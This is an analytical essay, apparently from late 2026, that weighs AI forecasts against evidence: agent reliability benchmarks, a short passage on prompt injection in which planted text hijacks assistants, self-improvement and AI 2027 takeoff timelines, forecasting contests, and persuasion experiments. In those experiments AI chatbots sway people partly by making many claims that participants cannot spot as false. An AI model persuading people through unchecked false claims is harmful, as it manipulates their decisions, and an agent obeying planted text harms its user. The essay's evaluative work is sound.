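The researchers average this over all the tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores 0.36 for consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the other 20% has the same success rate but scores the maximum of 1, and its user can learn which jobs to give it. The first agent has only about a one-in-three chance of getting a given task right five times in a row.

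Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Many models still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Newer models state their confidence more accurately and break rules much less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would matter a great deal in a shopping assistant.

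The overall score may understate the progress that a user would notice. It rewards agents for taking the same steps and using the same resources each time, and these count for twice as much as getting the same result. An assistant that booked the right flight through different steps each day would lose points. The score also leaves out rule-breaking, where newer models have improved markedly, because the researchers did not want an average to hide rare disasters. They had good reasons for both decisions, but both make the trend look flatter. Neither decision affects the finding of low outcome consistency, which matters more for Narayanan's condition.

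The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. They used only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and cut one benchmark to 26 tasks because of errors in the original. Two of them have also publicly argued for a thesis that slow gains in reliability would support. The team has published its definitions, so critics can recalculate the results with other weights.

### Which barriers have fallen?

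Narayanan had named four of the "half-dozen barriers" that held earlier assistants back. Cost is largely gone as a barrier for users, since Muse has a free version with weekly limits. It may still matter to the companies, since Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in Yuan and colleagues' test, although those tasks were much longer than most errands. Context has become easier to supply because people connect their inboxes and calendars, but the benchmark agents often failed to use information available to them. Reliability has improved, though not enough for Rabanser and colleagues to call the problem solved.

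The evidence is thinnest on prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an agent. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, and the reviewers used the assistant for errands without testing it against attacks. Meta's approval step limits what a hijacked assistant could do but doesn't prevent the hijacking. As a precaution, the Indian Express' reviewer connected only a Gmail account used for shopping. This protects the user's other email, but the assistant can't use that email when it would be helpful.

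The assistant that Cotra described has more or less arrived, but nobody has shown that any product has overcome all of Narayanan's barriers, so the verdict is "partly met". According to Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but should not be left to act alone. The 2026 products, which ask for approval before spending money, mostly work as assistants rather than acting alone. A qualifying product has to exist by 31 December, but Narayanan, as the judge, can give his answer later.

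The same products also count slightly against Cotra's view. She feared that AI companies wouldn't bother to build a great personal assistant, because building one would become much easier once AI had transformed their own research. Several companies have built personal assistants anyway, and Meta has spent heavily to find users.

### Would more money make an agent reliable?

Narayanan would also have accepted as a sign a reliable agent that was too slow and expensive to sell. Yuan and colleagues came close to testing whether extra computing can produce one. They let GPT-5.5 take up to 150, 300 or 500 steps, and it finished about 14% of the tasks at each limit. Opus 4.8 finished about 20% but generated about six times as much text per task. The researchers conclude that extra computing mostly produces partial progress. The comparison between the two models is imperfect, because the model changed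 along with the amount of computing.

This fits Narayanan's doubt that computing power alone would make agents reliable. It also fits Cotra's suspicion that agents are poor at noticing their own errors, since in the benchmark they devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes and repairing them. If developers fix that weakness alone and agents then complete far more tasks, Cotra will have been right about the cause, and Narayanan's expectation of a long wait will look wrong.

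In an open-world evaluation, an AI attempts a long, messy task in the real world and people study in detail what it did. These evaluations can show that such an agent is possible, but they often consist of a single run, and one success is little evidence of reliability.

### Skills learned in the laboratory

Meta may have trained Muse to book a restaurant mostly on simulated websites, which would be close to what Narayanan called the most convincing evidence, or it may have used large amounts of real browsing. Outsiders can't tell which. Some companies do plan to learn from deployment, since The Indian Express warns that they may review people's personal information and use it to improve their products. Narayanan's speed limit depends on this kind of learning, but the companies' use of it doesn't show that they had no other way to teach the skill.

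OSWorld 2.0 offers some indirect evidence about simulations. To build it, Yuan and colleagues recreated 31 websites, including a bank and an email service, and filled them with consistent records for invented people. Trained annotators designed about 90% of the tasks by hand. The team also asked a language model to propose tasks, but many of its proposals had unrealistic documents, combined unrelated steps or left loopholes an agent could exploit. Realistic practice environments were evidently still laborious to make in mid-2026, at least for a research group. A large AI company could spend much more on them.

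In the same study, agents that had almost mastered two-minute computer tasks did badly on longer ones, and often failed at tasks that people find easy. Skills did not transfer well even between two kinds of office work. Cotra's proposed test was whether training on games and simulations sharply reduces the real-world practice an AI needs, which the study did not measure. To find out, a company would have to train two similar models, only one of them with the simulated practice, and publish how much real data each needed afterwards.

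On context, the evidence so far favors Narayanan's view. Opus 4.8 scored its 20.6% at its highest reasoning setting, and agents in general did worst when they had to work out facts that the instructions left out. However, those facts were usually somewhere on the computer, whereas Narayanan's rock-paper-scissors example is about whether a model understands the situation it is in.

### Authority inside the AI companies

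Anthropic has published the figure that comes closest to Cotra's test. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. By Anthropic's definition, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. The company used its own models to make the ratings.

In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that "people still set our research priorities". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour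 tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Narayanan had agreed to something broader, an AI with a team lead's authority that also handles procurement and large sums of money. OpenAI's system is well short of that, as the word "intern" suggests. Claude's role is closer, but leading research under supervision isn't the same as deciding which research the company funds. Neither company's figure covers spending, purchasing or sales. The products are moving toward such work. Blaze Media reports that Duet can manage invoices and run payroll, though it was still a preview in November.

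The share of work AI does is also an awkward measure of its authority. Cotra and Narayanan had discussed a similar problem with counting how many software issues AI resolves. Once AI can handle one type of issue, people give it all issues of that type, and the ones left over are those it can't solve. Anthropic's index could instead overstate AI's authority. If Claude runs thousands of experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share of the work goes up even if people still make all the same decisions.

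The verdict is "partly met" because the change has been fast and, if Anthropic's figure is accurate, substantial, but the evidence is self-reported by companies that benefit from looking advanced. The internal records that Cotra asked for would be much stronger evidence.

### Has AI begun to improve itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that these self-improvement loops are not yet self-sustaining. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on its tests of the model, Anthropic finds no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

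Amodei can be right that a loop has started while Cunningham and colleagues are right that it can't yet keep itself going. Suppose each improvement AI makes to AI research leads to another half as large. An initial gain of 1 then adds a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of 2. The loop doubles the original gain, but the later gains shrink toward zero. If each improvement led to another at least as large, progress would continue without outside help.

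Anthropic's 26% doesn't contradict its system card either. If the figure were a share of working time and Claude did all of that work instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude may also speed up work that people lead. The system card rules out only a sustained doubling, so an AI R&D uplift of 1.5, which would matter a great deal over several years, would be consistent with it.

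Whether this condition has been met depends on the threshold, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not specify. If AI only has to help build better AI, the condition has arguably been met, but both sides expect that, so it would be almost useless for deciding between them. A stricter threshold would be a self-sustaining loop, which Narayanan and Kapoor's view makes unlikely in the near term and which is central to *AI 2027*. That threshold has not been met, and Amodei's essay does not claim that it has.

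### A cyber balance with one side missing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help is growing quickly, and its 2026 results are ahead of the earlier trend. These results measure how strong attackers' tools are becoming. Narayanan asked about the balance between attackers and defenders, which depends just as much on what defenders do with the same tools.

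Attackers' AI can get better at finding flaws while the balance moves towards defence. In an invented example, a system has 100 flaws. The attackers' AI finds 20 of them, but the defenders have already closed half of all the flaws, so the attackers can use about 10. A year later the attackers' AI finds 60, but the defenders' AI has closed 90% of the flaws, so the attackers can use only about 6 and the balance has moved towards defence. If the defenders had closed only 70%, the attackers could use about 18, and the balance would have moved towards attack. An evaluation that counts only the flaws attackers can find would give the same result in both cases.

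Real organisations also take time to install repairs, and attackers can strike in the meantime. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their May 2026 post on government intervention that testing models before release could tilt the balance by giving defenders more time to prepare. If so, the balance depends partly on how companies release their models, and a bad year for defenders might show that they had too little notice, not that the capability will always favour attackers. Narayanan has asked for repeated contests between automated attackers and defenders, which could separate the two explanations if the organisers varied the defenders' head start.

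Cotra first set her hypothetical smallpox trial in 2025, and no such result appeared that year. Later in the same conversation she imagined it happening in 2027, so her question to Narayanan about a pause still applies.

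## Has AI outperformed people at forecasting and persuasion?

Most of Narayanan's conditions describe things that AI might learn or that companies might let it do. He and Kapoor also made two concrete predictions about what AI will not do, in their original essay and again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans ..." at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

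Neither prediction has a date, and the qualifiers make both hard to refute. An AI that beat amateurs, or one expert working alone, would not refute the forecasting prediction as worded.

### Is there room above the best forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor think computing power helps less in forecasting than in chess, where a computer wins partly because it can calculate far more than a person can. In their view, the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple and accuracy depends mostly on training and good data, so a trained team with ordinary software can achieve nearly all the accuracy possible. The rest is irreducible error, which no forecaster can avoid because events are partly random.

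The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows what this means. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70%:

event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
event does not happen: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and averages a squared error of 0.21 over many such events (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Nobody can do better without more information, so 0.21 is the irreducible error. A forecaster who says 80% averages 0.22, and it takes a great many questions to detect a gap of only 0.01.

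In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Scott Alexander agreed that forecasting has some irreducible error but saw no reason to think that people are close to that limit. He argued that evolution did not select people for the best possible forecasting accuracy. He also argued that anyone who had declared a limit before either of two earlier advances would have been wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasters in about 1985, identified "superforecasters" who outperformed the previous best, and Metaculus later found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement might be small.

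Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander that they do not think biology sets the limit on human forecasting. In their view, people forecast well because they have mastered tools, including AI, and they would not expect an early human brought to the present to predict elections. Progress in AI can therefore improve human forecasts as well as AI forecasts. They also do not treat irreducible error as fixed, since better polling, for example, leads to better forecasts.

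That reply addresses the argument about the savanna but not the one about history. If better methods have repeatedly raised the human record, people were not near the limit before, and the reply offers no evidence that they are now. It also makes the prediction harder to test. A team allowed to use the best AI forecaster can always copy its answer, so AI could never get far ahead of the team. For the prediction to mean much, "simple" has to exclude AI forecasters and cover only tools like spreadsheets and programs that average forecasts.

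### Professionals and bots on the same questions

From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran the closest direct comparison of AI and human forecasters. Ten of its Pros, who are among the site's best forecasters, answered the same 99 questions as AI bots, which did not see the Pros' forecasts. Questions in the wider tournament included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

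Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On its head-to-head scale, a score below zero means the Pros did better than the bots. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' narrow lead could easily be luck. In the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 on 93 questions.

The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The bots were ahead on the 21 numeric questions and behind on the 63 yes-or-no questions and the nine multiple-choice ones, though these samples are too small to rely on. Nine of the ten individual Pros had a higher total score than any single bot.

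In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027. The spring result looks well ahead of that schedule, but the projection was for standard models given a standard prompt. The best tournament bots add software that searches for information, makes several forecasts and combines them. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

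The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half its questions come from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no statistically significant difference, but this doesn't establish that they are equally accurate.

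Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The institute thinks the market half is in some ways the better test, because its questions often require judgement about one-off events. The institute still described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed even the claim that AI had matched human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* pointed out that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated. Randomised trials in an earlier research project had found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company has a commercial interest, but its objection matters because Narayanan and Kapoor specified teams. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions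 in autumn 2026. These would be more recent, but the forecasters might still work alone.

Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems are really forecasting. Forecasters see the current market price on ForecastBench's market questions, so an AI can do well on them by repeating that price. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had beaten the market prices after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

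### The cup that an AI won

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth, among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang spent a couple of thousand dollars and, he estimates, less than 150 hours building the winning bot.

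This was a striking result, but it is weaker evidence than the spring comparison. Metaculus (2026) calls the cup its most popular human tournament, and anyone can enter, so the bots faced individuals of very mixed ability. The scoring rewards forecasters who stay close to the right answer for longest, which favors a program that can check the news all day. Luck also affects any single contest. A forecaster who works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, had every reason to claim more, but he wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments were "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

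Profits on prediction markets are harder still to interpret. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the market Kalshi, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says he used AI tools. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, and people hear about cases like this because they went so well. He was also a person forecasting with tools, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor think of human ability.

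### Level, but not yet ahead

None of these contests tested exactly what the two authors predicted. The cup compared bots with individuals, and ForecastBench used the median forecast of people working mostly alone. Metaculus's comparison comes closest. Its Pros are highly skilled, and some of them use AI for research. Ten Pros and the program that combined their forecasts could be called a team with a simple tool, although the teams in Good Judgment's trials discussed the questions together. Geopolitics was also only one of many subjects, and Metaculus broke down the results by type of question, not by subject.

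The results so far weaken the forecasting prediction but don't refute it. A tie is not "meaningfully outperform", and if people really are near the limit, a very good AI should catch up with them and then stop. The bots' rapid progress still counts against the prediction, because they closed almost all of a large gap in about a year and nothing in the scores yet suggests that they will stop at the human level. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The next few rounds should therefore be much more informative than those so far. A clear lead over the Pros, especially on geopolitical questions, would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, and several years of ties would be good evidence for the limit they propose.

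Even if AI had a clear lead, people could still disagree about whether it outperformed them "meaningfully". For example, Good Judgment reports that before the US Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. If the market's estimate was 92%, the superforecasters' advantage on the Brier score was 0.0064. An advantage that small might be worth a lot of money to a hedge fund but would probably make no noticeable difference to a foreign ministry.

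Conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, are harder. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but that nobody has shown the same for conditional ones. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on these. Governments often need conditional forecasts, although the original prediction does not mention them.

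### AI against debaters and canvassers

The winner is clearer in persuasion than in forecasting. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

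The table shows how much each group of people changed agreement compared with the control group, and how much more the AI changed it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
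| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then returned for coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

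The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

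This counts against the reasoning behind the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that in forecasting, unlike in chess, computing power gives no decisive advantage in speed, and they said the same of persuasion. In a text conversation, speed apparently did give AI a decisive advantage.

Their qualifier about tools still matters. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. This kept the persuaders from using AI-written text, but also from using prepared answers. A searchable library of good paragraphs is the sort of simple tool the authors had in mind, and it might help a human team recover much of the lost speed.

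When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Is a donation against the donor's own interest?

The first three experiments do not test the prediction directly, because they measured whether people agreed with a policy rather than what they did. The fourth comes closer because it measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

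Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3p per person, a little more than three times the canvassers' 6.6p. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead of 14.7p is well established. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1 to keep or donate, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

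If self-interest means only financial interest, every donor acted against it. On that reading, AI has beaten trained individuals at persuading people to act against their self-interest, and only the qualifiers about teams and tools keep the prediction from having failed. But an ordinary charity appeal would then count too, and the authors probably didn't mean that. Many donors want to help children and are glad that someone asked. The AI was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, which gives people a reason to donate that they may well endorse afterwards.

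A more natural reading covers acts that leave people worse off by their own standards, such as sending savings to a fraudster. Hackenburg and colleagues did not try to persuade anyone to do that, and they acknowledge that £1 is a low stake. People may give up a small bonus easily but strongly resist risking their savings. On this reading, the persuasion prediction has not been tested as worded, though the experiments have weakened the case for it. The finding that people rarely noticed false claims is the most worrying, because people who can't recognise them are easier to talk into bad decisions.

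In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that AI manipulation of elections, which many people had thought imminent, had not materialised. That fits their view that capability alone does not produce harm, but it is weak evidence for the prediction about persuasion, since a campaign can choose not to use a persuasive AI or fail to get voters to talk to it. A direct test would pay people for choosing the better of two financial products and have either an AI or a trained team with prepared scripts try to talk them into the worse one. Researchers could keep the losses small and refund them afterwards.

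## What did AI 2027 predict for 2025 and 2026, and how has it scored?

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo and his co-authors dated nearly every prediction in *AI 2027*. They also gave figures for the revenue, computing power and research speed of the fictional company OpenBrain. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario against events through the end of 2025. Their review for the AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed depicted in the scenario, and that most of the story's other details were on schedule.

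They have since raised that grade. In November 2026 an outside assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up research more than the scenario had depicted for that date, although some of the scenario's other figures for the end of 2026 are still far from being reached.

### What the scenario put numbers on

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded fifteen numerical predictions. Seven concern compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. The table gives the main results by category, with revenue and valuation on separate lines.

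| Category | In the scenario | In reality | Pace (1 = on schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Time horizon | A curve that leads to superhuman coding in March 2027 | METR's 80% horizons to the end of 2025 | 1.04, or 0.66 against the original graph |
| Revenue | $18 billion a year by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
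| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) | 0.44 |
| Compute | Steady growth, including larger training runs | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps the largest run | Mostly on schedule |
| AI R&D uplift | A rise from an already noticeable level | A rise from a lower level | 0.17 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real bugs in open-source software. The best score was 72% when the scenario began, and AI 2027 predicted it would rise 13 points, to 85%. Claude Opus 4.1 raised it 2.5 points, to 74.5%. Forecasters in a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test.

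Faulty tests in the benchmark may explain part of the miss. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so an AI that hadn't seen the answers beforehand would have struggled to reach 85%.

The exception on compute is the size of the largest training run. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. They say they are very unsure, and companies keep these details secret.

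### From a list of predictions to a speed

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed that *AI 2027* depicted. For a single milestone, the calculation is short:

pace = time the scenario took ÷ time the real world took

OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion two months later, in June, but OpenAI took six months, until October, or about a third of the predicted pace. Lifland has given the authors' own figure as 44%. The difference probably comes from the exact dates, which matter a lot over such a short period. Counting from the start of April, June is two to three months away and October six to seven, so the pace could be anywhere from 29% to 50%.

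The graders averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave overall results of 58% to 66%. Without this grouping, the fifteen predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders prefer the lower figures because the seven predictions about compute would otherwise dominate, and they are more unsure how capable an AI a given amount of compute will produce than how much compute there will be.

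A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose all seven compute predictions are exactly on schedule and the other eight, spread over four categories, are progressing at half the predicted pace. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 73%, while weighting the five categories equally gives 60%.

A pace also implies new dates for the rest of the story. The scenario starts in April 2025 and depicts the takeoff over the course of 2027, which is between 21 and 33 months later. At 65% of that speed:

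21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027
33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or June 2029

Lifland and Kokotajlo accordingly wrote that the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They didn't adopt this as their forecast because they expect compute and research staff to grow more slowly. After adjusting for that, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The graph with a mistake in it

AI 2027's score on time horizons depends on which of two curves counts as the prediction. Its April 2025 model produced many possible curves, and the authors picked a central one from those that lead to a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario. METR's measurements of the 80% time horizon had risen at 1.04 times the speed that curve predicted. But the published graph contained an error and showed a faster curve, and the measurements had risen at only 0.66 times the speed that one predicted.

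Someone who grades public commitments strictly would use the graph, because that is what readers saw. The corrected curve is the better guide to whether the story is on schedule, because it leads to the story's dates. The authors add that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, it would have predicted a pace between the two.

Being on schedule at the end of 2025 was also easier than staying on schedule through 2026. A more ordinary trend could have stayed close to the corrected curve for the first few months, but the curve climbs to about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

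One reader raised a related problem under the AI Futures Project's post. In the story, OpenBrain finishes training a model called Agent-1 in late 2025. On the April graph, Agent-1 appears to have an 80% horizon of between one week and one month of work, which no real model had come close to. Yet the graders marked most of the text about Agent-1 as accurate. They were grading the text's descriptions, such as a model that is especially good at helping with AI research, which are vague enough to fit a much weaker model.

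### The rest of the 2025 story

AI 2027 describes a mid-2025 "personal assistant" that orders a burrito, asks before it buys, and struggles to find users. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July, with an animation of it booking a trip, and few people used it. AI 2027 also describes coding agents that work more like employees than tools. By September, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo think real coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they had expected.

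AI 2027 was wrong about how close the race between companies would be. In its scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it, but the graders put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since each was ahead in different areas.

The same reader pointed out that OpenBrain seems to withhold its best model for months, while real companies were releasing theirs after about a month. The author who replied agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. This part of the scenario looks more accurate now, because by autumn 2026 Anthropic had three unreleased models more capable than its public ones. It had finished training the first in July.

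Two other grades are debatable. AI 2027 predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users prompted it and partly without prompting. The graders list this as a possible counterexample. They also count the prediction about bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that both companies did so as a precaution, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration that AI helps people build such weapons.

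### Why uplift scored 17%

In the scenario, AI R&D uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. Nobody can observe this uplift directly. In February it scored lowest of any category, largely because of an experiment METR published after *AI 2027* appeared.

METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use early-2025 AI tools on each of their tasks. The tasks took about 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. The *AI 2027* forecasters concluded that they had overestimated uplift at the start of their scenario. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning of the year.

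In an independent assessment in spring 2026, the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the score that mattered. It wrote that uplift was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, and that the headline 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmarks and data centres, which are less directly connected to what AI can do in the real world.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the 17% is easy to misread, because uplift had been growing at roughly the speed they expected but from a lower starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scenario has uplift rising steadily from 1.10 to 1.22 over nine months, but it actually rises from 1.02 to 1.12. The actual gain is 0.10 against a predicted 0.12, or 83% of the expected speed. But the scenario reaches 1.12 after six weeks, which is only 17% of nine months.

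Second Thoughts accepted the explanation and corrected its post, but its underlying argument still holds. If uplift started lower than AI 2027 assumed, AI research is behind the scenario's schedule, as its authors acknowledge. The 17% is therefore a reasonable sign that research is behind schedule, though a poor measure of its speed. It also lowers the overall grade considerably. If the five categories count equally and average 65%, the other four average 77%.

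Later evidence on uplift was better for the scenario, but inconsistent. METR repeated its study and found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks these numbers are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might forbid it. Anthropic's technical staff, by contrast, reported a median uplift of 2x in a survey that the graders cited in February, and an average of 4x in April 2026.

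The staff figures are self-reported, and METR's first trial showed how unreliable such reports can be. The figures also cover only coding. If coding takes up 40% of a project and nothing else changes, doing it four times as fast makes the whole project only about 1.4 times as fast. Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments, which depend on how much compute the company has.

### The grade goes up

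In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were included and how they were combined, but kept 75% as the single best figure.

The new range is not directly comparable with February's 65%. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one that missed on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, which had mostly been accurate. They also began estimating uplift separately for public models and for models that companies use internally. It is reasonable to stop grading mid-2025 predictions by August 2026, but readers can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress and how much from the change in predictions.

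AI 2027's biggest error in August was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The forecasters had tied this prediction to one survey, which showed no increase. AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. A reader replied that this impression came from the sort of people they talk to, and that he trusted the survey more. One of the forecasters agreed that, without other evidence, people should trust the survey over the forecasters' own impressions. He also noted that public attention has no effect on how fast AI improves, so leaving it out of the calculation would have produced a faster pace and earlier dates.

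### Four markers for the end of 2026

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo named the figures they would watch for the rest of the year. With less than four weeks left, the results are very mixed.

| Marker for the end of 2026 | Latest evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $55 billion annualised revenue for the leading company | More than $65 billion at Anthropic by the end of July, according to one source | Met |
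| $2.5 trillion valuation | About $1.4 trillion, sought by OpenAI in September | Missed, unless a valuation rises sharply |
| AI R&D uplift of 1.9 | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI | Probably met, on uncertain evidence |
| 80% time horizon of about three working weeks | 3 hours 6 minutes in May | Missed on METR's tasks |

Reuters reported the Anthropic revenue figure in August, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Both relied on unnamed sources, but even a sizeable error would leave the leading company above $55 billion. Kokotajlo puts a lot of weight on revenue because customers pay for what AI can do for them. Second Thoughts agreed that the revenues were extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought them low for AI as capable as its benchmark scores imply. That suggests either that companies find AI hard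 to integrate, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, or that the benchmarks overstate its abilities.

The February grading used a valuation marker of $2.5 trillion, but Lifland later noted that the scenario itself seems to show $3 trillion in December 2026, after $1 trillion in April. At the end of September, OpenAI was asking investors for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which the scenario passes in about mid-June if its valuation grows steadily between April and December. Since April 2025, the real world had therefore covered about 14.5 months of the scenario in 18 months, a pace of 80%. This assumes that investors agreed to the price. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a successful sale could change the result.

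### Five doublings in eight months

A working week is 40 hours, so three weeks are 120 hours. METR's highest 80% time horizon in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. To get from one to the other by the end of the year:

120 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 39 times longer, or about 5.3 doublings
34 weeks ÷ 5.3 ≈ 6.4 weeks for each doubling

If the horizon doubled every three months instead, it would reach about 19 hours by New Year. The *AI 2027* team has a newer model, and in the version they adjusted by hand to match the scenario's speed, the horizon reaches about a year of work by the end of 2026.

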